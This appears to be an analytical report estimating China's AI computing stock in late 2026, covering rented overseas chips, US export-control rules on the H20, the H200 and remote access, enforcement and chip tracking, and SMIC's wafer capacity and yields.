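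King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set lower and upper limits instead. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity set aside for American AI developers. That left about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent. Her lower limit, based on press reports of actual rentals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it. The upper limit measures the rental market and is almost no guide to Chinese demand, so her estimate is closer to ChinaTalk's than the published range suggests.

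Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not who uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus in Johor held 584,000 H100e in October 2026, more than half of ChinaTalk's April figure for all rented chips. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, reports that DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. That is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't show how much of this campus ByteDance uses.

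Chinese developers can use distant rented chips for large training runs, because training chips need fast links to one another but their distance from the engineers matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, the Carnegie Endowment reports. In April, ChinaTalk also argued that long-distance delays would probably stop Chinese developers from using rented chips this way. By November it had changed its view and estimated that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

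Figures for chip ownership understate the computing power Chinese developers have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, and its figures for China also exclude smuggled chips. That leaves legal imports and Chinese-designed chips, and ChinaTalk's medians for these two channels add up to less than half of its total.

### Does the demand estimate confirm the count?

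Nick Corvino, who made ChinaTalk's other estimate, added up workloads. The largest inference workload came from companies using AI models through their own software. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Serving them takes at least 41,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. Corvino added guesses for other American providers, assumed that Chinese companies use 40% as much as American ones, and estimated that Chinese companies need 50,000 H100e. Casual chatbot use by 300 million people needs only about 1,000. He put surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000 and trusted that number least.

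All inference came to 237,000 H100e running at any moment. The steps from there to 2.8 million are short:

- Inference chips in service are busy 55% of the time: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000.
- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, and each training chip works 2,336 hours (four months at 80%): 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000.
- The minimum installed base is the sum of the two, about 558,000.
- That base is 20% of all the chips China has: 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

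The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the result by five. The 20% is the midpoint of a range of 10% to 30% that Corvino took from conversations and common estimates. China would have 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare results until both had finished, so neither adjusted his numbers to match. But a range this wide would have been compatible with almost any reasonable chip count.

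The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips and Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips running at a given moment. Spread over a year, his training hours keep only about 34,000 H100e busy at once. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 H100e running. If these were 20% of the fleet, the fleet would be 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's figure.

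There is little outside evidence on the true share. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, relays local reports that some new Chinese facilities use as little as 20% of their capacity. Those are the worst cases, and they don't indicate how much of its capacity a well-run ByteDance cluster uses.

So the agreement between the two estimates should add very little confidence. The workloads are more useful as a lower limit, since China could hardly run the services Corvino lists with far fewer than 558,000 H100e. Even that limit goes out of date quickly. AI agents have caused an exponential surge in token use, according to a report by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, described in China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). Corvino calculated that a fivefold rise in inference during 2026, about the recent global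 rate, would imply 11 million H100e by the end of the year if the 20% stayed the same. It probably wouldn't, because companies with growing demand and few new chips would use their idle ones first.

### Official Chinese totals

Reports give China's national totals in exaFLOPS, each equal to a million teraFLOPS. Dividing a total by the speed of an H100 converts it to H100e, but that speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, and the reports often omit which precision they use.

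| Date | Reported total (exaFLOPS) | Stated precision | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 16-bit | 0.8 million | – |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | none | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | none | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

The June figure comes from a Chinese industry conference, as reported in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). A reader of ChinaTalk's count found the next figure in a government speech, and the latest appears in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, an article on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. The reported total almost exactly doubled, as it would have if officials had switched from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds in the second half of 2025, even with no new chips. Real growth could also explain the doubling, but IDC had projected only 1,037 exaFLOPS for the end of the year.

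At 16 bits, the end-of-2025 figure is 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. At 8 bits, it is less than half of ChinaTalk's count. Treating the 16-bit match as confirmation would mean choosing the precision because it gave the answer we expected.

A total would not show the type of chip even if the precision were known. One exaFLOPS at 16 bits could be about 1,000 H100s or 6,800 H20s. The H20s would serve far more users, while the H100s would be easier to build into a training cluster. The totals also cover only capacity in China, so they leave out chips rented abroad. It is unclear whether companies report smuggled chips. The totals are best used to measure growth within a single series, and only if its definition hasn't changed.

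### Counts from late 2026

Newer counts are much higher than ChinaTalk's April estimate. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews. The Hindustan Times reports that the Institute's total is nearly a quarter rented chips and a fifth smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of the supply, and that the rented clusters good enough for advanced training total about 1.2 million H100e. Those two figures imply a total supply of around 6 million H100e.

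| Count | Total (H100e) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 2.8 million | 1.0 million (36%) | 0.45 million (16%) |
| Institute for Progress, October | 4.6 million | 1.0 million (22%) | about 0.9 million (20%) |
| ChinaTalk, November | about 6 million (implied) | about 1.2 million (20%) | – |

The rented share fell from more than a third to about a fifth because the rest of the stock grew or the analysts found more of it. The number of rented chips didn't fall. ChinaTalk's April figure of 1.0 million rented chips was probably too high for its date. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants ChinaTalk believes are mostly Chinese, added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October. Adding that to the April figure would give far more than 1.2 million. Zakaria may have included clusters still under construction, though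 the November figure may also leave out smaller rentals.

Most of the increase in the Institute for Progress's total must come from chips made in China or imported legally, which it counts at about 2.7 million H100e and ChinaTalk counts at 1.4 million. Legal imports can't explain much of the gap, since China has in effect blocked the H200. Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million chips, would add 0.75 to 1.15 million H100e, depending on the mix of models. The rest would have to come from other Chinese designers or from higher estimates of what China already had.

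A reasonable estimate for early December 2026 is about 5 million H100e. The range is roughly 3.2 to 8.6 million if we assume the same relative uncertainty as in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Most of that uncertainty is about chips that already exist, so a better forecast of future production won't remove it.

Comparisons with the United States vary even more because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. King compares ownership and puts China's projected compute in 2026 at less than 5% of America's, an American lead of more than twenty to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* states that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If China has 4.6 million H100e, that can't be a ratio of total stocks, because the American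 stock would then be 74 million. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and even if that has since grown 2.6-fold, the total is only 52 million. ServerNews attributes the sixteenfold figure to the Institute for Progress and describes it as an advantage in training compute, which is much more plausible.

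## Judging what foreign chips and rented computing will still be available

About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's April count came from foreign chips that Chinese companies imported, smuggled or rented. Governments can change that supply within weeks, much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so forecasting it mostly means forecasting US and Chinese policy.

### What each round of rules let through

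The first American controls, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and links to other chips that reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 chips, cut their links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek could therefore still get chips good enough to train V3 under the first round of rules.

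BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. The new rule dropped the test for links and limited arithmetic alone, using TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a licence if its density was 3.2 or more. The H20 fits just inside both limits:

- TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368, against a limit of 2,400.
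- Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 square millimetres ≈ 2.9, against a limit of 3.2.

The rule had no limit on memory bandwidth, which is why the H20 could have so much of it.

In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then, however, Chinese regulators were discouraging Chinese firms from buying the H20 and had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied. As a result, few more H20s reached China.

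Until 2025, forecasters could safely assume that Nvidia would respond to a new American export limit with a new chip just below it. Since then, they have also had to judge which chips Beijing will let in.

### Why the licensed H200s did not arrive

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 requires exporters to certify that the sales won't divert foundry capacity from American customers, and Chinese buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Every shipment must also pass through the United States for third-party testing before export.

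The most important condition for a forecast is the volume cap, which limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. To sell China the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations warned about, Nvidia would need to have shipped six million of them for use in the United States. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's total output for 2026 at 5.9 million chips, most of them newer models. Unless BIS also counts several earlier years of H200 sales, Nvidia could never have sold China three million under the rule as written.

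The cap had little effect. Beijing reportedly withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s already in Hong Kong, and Nvidia stopped shipping more. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland, so an American licence could get the chips into Hong Kong but not into the mainland.

Those 600,000 chips would add 600,000 H100e, or 12%, to a Chinese stock of roughly 5 million. They would also be among the best training chips in the country. Beijing is more likely to let in most of them or almost none than about half, so it is better to run the forecast once with them and once without than to add half of them to the total.

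People often mistakenly count licensed chips as delivered chips. A sale needs an American licence, Chinese approval, a willing buyer and a manufacturer with chips to spare, and in 2026 Chinese approval was missing. Beijing could change its mind quickly if Chinese developers fell too far behind, or if the new American limits on rented chips left them short of computing power.

### The November rule on rented chips

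Renting grew because of a gap in US export rules. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its offices in other countries. BIS restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian or American company could buy the chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and had no replacement for the next 18 months.

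The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to a "significant volume" of compute, defined as an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. The same restriction covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case.

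Some details decide how easily a Chinese company could get around the rule:

- **Linked sites count together.** Two data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, even if only a network connects them.
- **Middlemen count.** A company in a third country needs the same clearance if it rents the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese firm, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).
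- **Later changes count.** If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence then.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees. This matters a lot for ByteDance, which is probably the largest Chinese renter and whose main business is recommending videos. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. It applies only to compute used exclusively for recommendations (National Law Review, 2026), and someone must file information with BIS to claim it. But chips used for recommendations can also train a language model at other times, and neither satellite images nor import records would show that this was happening.

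A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of smuggling there unacceptable. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption would let Oracle bring more chips into Johor without this licence, but if the chips were for ByteDance, Oracle would still need a licence under the other part of the rule.

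The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) infers that the rule does not cover computing rented from those sites either. Chinese developers could therefore try to move their rentals to the United States. I don't expect much of this, since American cloud companies depend on the US government's goodwill and officials can easily question them, but the gap in the rule is worth watching.

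### What 12 million TPP is enough for

By National Law Review's count, it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or four racks of its GB300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

On 758 H100s, the earlier run of 5e26 operations would take about 19,300 days, or 53 years. Smaller jobs look very different.

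| Job | Compute needed | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 2.66 million chip-hours | about 5 months |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7e24 operations | about 1 year |
| A run of 5e26 operations | 14.6 million H100-days | about 53 years |

The first row uses DeepSeek's own chip-hours, and the other two assume 40% utilisation. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing to repeat DeepSeek's best-known training run of 2024 without anyone needing a licence, though a model of that quality would no longer be close to the frontier. The threshold also allows a lot of light use, since it is about three-quarters of the 1,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates 300 million casual chatbot users would need.

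The effect of the 12 million limit depends heavily on whether each customer's access is measured separately or added up across all the Chinese customers of a data centre. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, notes that the text leaves this open. If access is measured separately, a data centre with 20 small Chinese customers could give them about 15,000 H100e between them. If it is added up, the limit for all 20 together would be 757 H100s.

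On either reading, a developer could rent just under the limit at many unlinked sites. A hundred sites would give it about 76,000 H100e to answer customers, run small experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, none of which needs fast links between distant chips. The developer could not easily combine the sites for one large pretraining run, and if it connected them closely enough to try, they would probably count as linked. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 such sites to replace all of the roughly 1 million H100e they rent today.

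### Was renting already illegal?

BIS now says that part of this was never allowed. Its 2023 rule covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads those words as including chips in someone else's data centre if a Chinese company is the main user. National Law Review points out that this reading would make some past rentals violations, although the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past deployments as contestable.

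BIS's history makes it hard to defend the claim that it had the power to control rented computing all along. It had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services.

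The legal argument could either reduce Chinese access to rented computing or help preserve it. An operator who might face penalties for past rentals has a reason to drop Chinese customers quietly instead of sending BIS an application that describes them. But an operator with a lot to lose could also challenge the rule in court. The requirement on companies that ship chips looks fairly safe from a challenge, since export law exists to control shipments. The requirement on data centres that already have their chips is more vulnerable, and it is the one that affects existing rentals.

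The rule could also change without a lawsuit, because it is an interim rule and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it.

### How enforcement would work

BIS can't inspect every data centre in Asia, so the rule makes chip sellers do much of the checking. A seller must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't or can't provide enough information. A seller who goes ahead without resolving the doubt therefore can't claim ignorance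 later.

This gives BIS the most power over data centres that want more chips. An operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next two generations of chips has a strong reason to turn away a doubtful tenant, while one whose buildings are already full has much less to fear from "future export restrictions". AnJie Broad thinks that operators who carry on without a licence could also face fines or a place on the Entity List, the American list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled goods.

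High demand for chips should also make operators more likely to obey the rule. If American and Asian developers are queuing for capacity, an operator can replace a Chinese tenant without losing much money. Operators such as DayOne are exceptions, because obeying the rule could mean losing the one customer that provides most of their revenue.

Ownership checks have limits because the test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders don't by themselves bring a company under the rule, so a start-up that really has moved to Singapore can keep renting computing. A start-up that trains models there for a firm in Beijing can't, but proving what it does with its models is much harder than checking its address. BIS has tried to anticipate this by asking about indirect control as well as ownership.

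Governments in the region could make checking easier. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate because it needs American chips whoever rents its data centres, but it also earns money from Chinese tenants.

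#### Tracking where chips are

Chips could also help report their own location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can make it look closer only by extracting the secret key that produces its code.

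Nvidia announced location software for its chips in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers would not. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require some form of location verification for export-controlled chips. This would have helped trace the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites. It would not restrict Chinese companies from renting chips, because rented chips remain where their owners report them to be.

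Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. That includes the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS's authority over rented chips a firmer legal basis, and the bill that would require chip tracking. A forecast for 2027 shouldn't count on either. Even if Congress required tracking next year, the requirement would take time to reach new chips, and most of the chips already smuggled would stay untracked.

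Closing one route also increases demand for the others. Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers while they could rent the same chips in Johor, apparently within the law. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling works out at 330,000 H100e a year over 2024 and 2025. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours should make smuggling harder, but the loss of rented chips should make it more profitable. I don't know which effect will be larger, so keeping the 2024–2025 rate, with a wide range around it, seems better than assuming that the stricter rule will reduce smuggling.

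### How much rented compute will remain

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' remote access would grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e during 2027. If the projection was roughly right, stopping this growth would limit China's compute next year more than losing Huawei's entire 2026 output would.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 by AnJie Broad's calculation. The firm stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect must arrive sooner, by 21 December 2026, to be exempt from it, according to Dechert's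 *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

Here is what different outcomes would mean for the end of 2027, starting from 1 million H100e of existing rentals.

| Outcome | Rented compute (H100e) | Change from the earlier projection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as projected before the rule | 2.8 million | – |
| Existing rentals continue, no growth | 1.0 million | −1.8 million |
| Half of existing rentals continue, no growth | 0.5 million | −2.3 million |
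| Only rentals below the threshold, at 100 sites | 0.08 million | −2.7 million |

The second and third rows seem the most likely to me, which would put rented compute between 0.5 and 1 million H100e. New growth needs new chips, and the rule is strongest when chips are shipped. Existing rentals are harder to stop, and case-by-case review gives the administration room to approve some of them, perhaps as part of a trade deal. This estimate is largely a guess about politics, and a few large licences or refusals in February should change it substantially.

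Even strict enforcement wouldn't take away what Chinese developers have already gained from rented chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed completes about 3e26 operations in 90 days, so a developer with access to one could finish a very large training run before the February deadline. The finished model is a file that the developer can copy to China and run on other chips. We should therefore expect a delay between the loss of rented clusters and any visible effect on Chinese models.

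H20s and H800s already in China will keep working whatever BIS decides, and companies that expect a ban have reason to stock up before it. But even if none of these chips fail, a fixed stock will make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the stock will have 38% of its present share after one year and 15% after two. Old imports can keep China's AI services running for years while becoming nearly irrelevant to the largest training runs.

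### Would selling more chips slow China's own industry?

American supporters of chip sales argue that export controls have helped Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve them. Supporters say that selling China good American chips, but not the best ones, would win back those customers, keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, and bring in revenue for American research. On this view, China would get somewhat more compute now but have a weaker chip industry later.

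Opponents answer that China's chipmakers already sell everything they can make. A shortage of advanced manufacturing tools and memory, both also subject to US export controls, limits their output, so an imported H200 adds to China's compute without displacing an Ascend chip. Nvidia's output is also limited, so a chip that goes to China may be one that an American developer doesn't get.

In the short run, the numbers support the opponents' case much more strongly. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong provide as much compute as 1.2 million Ascend 950DTs. Selling them would leave China with no extra compute only if it eliminated most of Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.5 million chips, and nobody claims that it would.

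Over a longer period, a small effect on growth could matter more. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that Chinese companies would make chips equivalent to 1 million H100s this year and increase output by 60% annually without American sales, but by only 50% with them. Suppose also that Nvidia sells China 600,000 H200s every year.

| After | Compute from imports (H100e) | Domestic output lost (H100e) |
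|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 million | 0.1 million |
| 3 years | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 4 years | 2.4 million | 2.6 million |
| 5 years | 3.0 million | 5.5 million |

With the sales, China has more compute for three years and less from the fourth. The supporters' argument therefore holds only if sales slow domestic growth by about ten percentage points a year, and only for someone who cares more about 2031 than 2028. The early compute matters more to anyone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive.

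I can find little evidence of a slowdown that large. The schedule for DeepSeek's Ascend cluster depends on Huawei's production, as we would expect if supply is the limit. Beijing's treatment of the H200 seems to suggest otherwise, since officials who block imports to protect Chinese chipmakers presumably believe the competition would hurt them. But it also shows that Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers whatever Washington decides. If American sales seriously threatened the domestic industry, Beijing would probably restrict them again.

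For now, a forecast should count each H200 that actually enters China as almost entirely additional to domestic supply. If Huawei began to accumulate unsold Ascend chips, that would be a good reason to revise this assumption, because it would mean that Huawei's factories had caught up with demand.

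## Estimating how many processors China can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the country's advanced logic dies. Forecasting its output requires four numbers: how many wafers it starts, how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of those dies work (the yield), and how many dies go into each chip. Anyone who knows a chip's dimensions can work out the dies per wafer and the dies per chip. SMIC doesn't publish wafer starts or yields for its advanced processes, and outside estimates differ widely.

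### Printing 7 nm-class chips without EUV

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, with a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. In one exposure, these "immersion" machines can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. The lines in the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. (The "7 nm" is a name for the generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print those layers in one exposure.

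SMIC gets round this by multipatterning. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, then fills in the lines between. Each extra pass requires coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and measuring the wafer again, and the new lines must fall within a few nanometres of the right place. Small errors build up from pass to pass, and heavier use wears out the machines faster, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. If 99% of dies came through each pass undamaged, 74% would survive 30 passes but only 55% would survive 60.

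The extra steps also take time. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with about three months on similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3, its densest process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, reaches about 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, which found that SMIC had improved its density but was still significantly behind global rivals on efficiency. Density figures from different sources often don't match. Huawei's roadmap lists its 2025 phone chip at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, 37% more than Epoch AI's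 figure for N+3, probably because Huawei and Epoch AI count transistors differently.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%, to around 137 million. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably first use it for an AI chip in late 2028. N+5 will follow, but TSMC is also advancing, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay at roughly double SMIC's through 2030. David Dai of the broker Bernstein is more pessimistic, saying in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. These views differ little in practice, because a 20% gain in two years is slow by the industry's standards. Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking logic dies, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend before 2030.

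### From wafers to working chips

The basic estimate is one line of arithmetic:

chips per year = wafers started per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A wafer is 300 millimetres across. Each of the Ascend 950's two logic dies is about 400 square millimetres, so a wafer has enough area for about 177 of them. Some of those would extend past the round edge, and a standard correction for this reduces the number to about 143.

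Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random and a single defect ruins a die, then:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. It assumes that 70% of the dies work:

- Defect density: −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 ≈ 0.0026 per square millimetre, or 0.26 per square centimetre.
- Yield at 400 square millimetres: exp(−400 × 0.0026) ≈ 35%.
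- Yield at 800 square millimetres: exp(−800 × 0.0026) ≈ 12%.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone chip) | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At this defect density, Huawei's switch from 665 to 400 square millimetre dies yields more than three times as many good dies per wafer and about twice as much working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as the way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

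Now suppose SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950.

- Wafers: 20,000 × 12 = 240,000 a year.
- Dies: 240,000 × 143 ≈ 34.3 million.
- Good dies: 34.3 million × 35% ≈ 12 million.
- Chips: 12 million ÷ 2 ≈ 6 million.

Packaging losses would reduce the 6 million chips to 4.8 million, at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumed for earlier Ascends. Before those losses, the 6 million chips equal 3 million H100 equivalents, more than three times the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

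The result depends on yield as much as on wafers.

| Yield at 400 mm² | Defects per cm² | Two-die chips per year from 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.67 | 1.2 million |
| 20% | 0.40 | 3.4 million |
| 35% | 0.26 | 6.0 million |
| 40% | 0.23 | 6.9 million |
| 60% | 0.13 | 10.3 million |
| 80% | 0.06 | 13.7 million |

Halving the defects from 0.26 to 0.13 would raise output by about 70% without a single extra wafer.

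Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows which row is right. The Hindustan Times article reports that industry insiders put the yield from SMIC's approach at about 40%, against the usual 80%, but it doesn't give a die size, without which the yield is almost useless for a forecast. If the 40% applies to dies as large as the Ascend 950's, 20,000 wafers a month would make 6.9 million chips. If it applies to small phone chips, the same defect density would leave only 7% of Ascend dies working, and the same number of wafers would make 1.2 million chips.

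The formula also slightly underestimates how many large dies will work. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on a die that is already ruined. Designers can also include spare arithmetic units and switch off the broken ones, which keeps some dies with defects usable. The formula is more reliable for comparing die sizes than for predicting how many dies of one size will work.

N+4 might increase the number of processors China can make from each wafer. A design that takes 400 square millimetres on N+3 would need about 330 on N+4. At the same defect density, a wafer would give about 50% more good dies. But N+4 needs more complex patterning, and a new process usually starts with more defects than a mature one. If defect density were about 45% higher, the gain would disappear.

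### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC could have made every logic die in the Ascends that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Huawei evaded American export controls by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

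They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so those shipments contained about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough even if packaging had ruined a fifth of them.

SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei couldn't finish many of these chips for lack of memory, so it may have started 2026 with a large stock of unused dies. It can use them in more 910Cs but not in the Ascend 950, which has a different, smaller die, so Huawei depends on SMIC's current production for its newest chips.

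SMIC would need more than ten months to replace the TSMC dies if it produced 20,000 wafers a month. At 14 good dies per wafer, replacing them would take about 207,000 wafers.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also uses shell companies to get TSMC to make its server processors and the switches that connect its AI chips. They don't prove this, but if they are right, SMIC has more capacity left to make Ascends.

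### How many advanced wafers SMIC can start

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and they call that figure conservative. A few months later, Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number for the whole country, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The sources said China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

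| Estimate | What it covers | Starting point (wafers a month) | Expected or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei's sources, via Reuters | China, "relatively advanced" chips | under 20,000 in February 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

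Part of the difference may come from comparing capacity with output. A factory can have the machines for 45,000 wafers a month and still make far fewer while its engineers get new lines working. But that can't explain the whole difference, because SemiAnalysis's figure for 7 nm and below is near the top of the range that Tom's Hardware gives for all processes from 22 nm down, including several older and easier ones. The SemiAnalysis figure therefore looks too high for the end of 2025.

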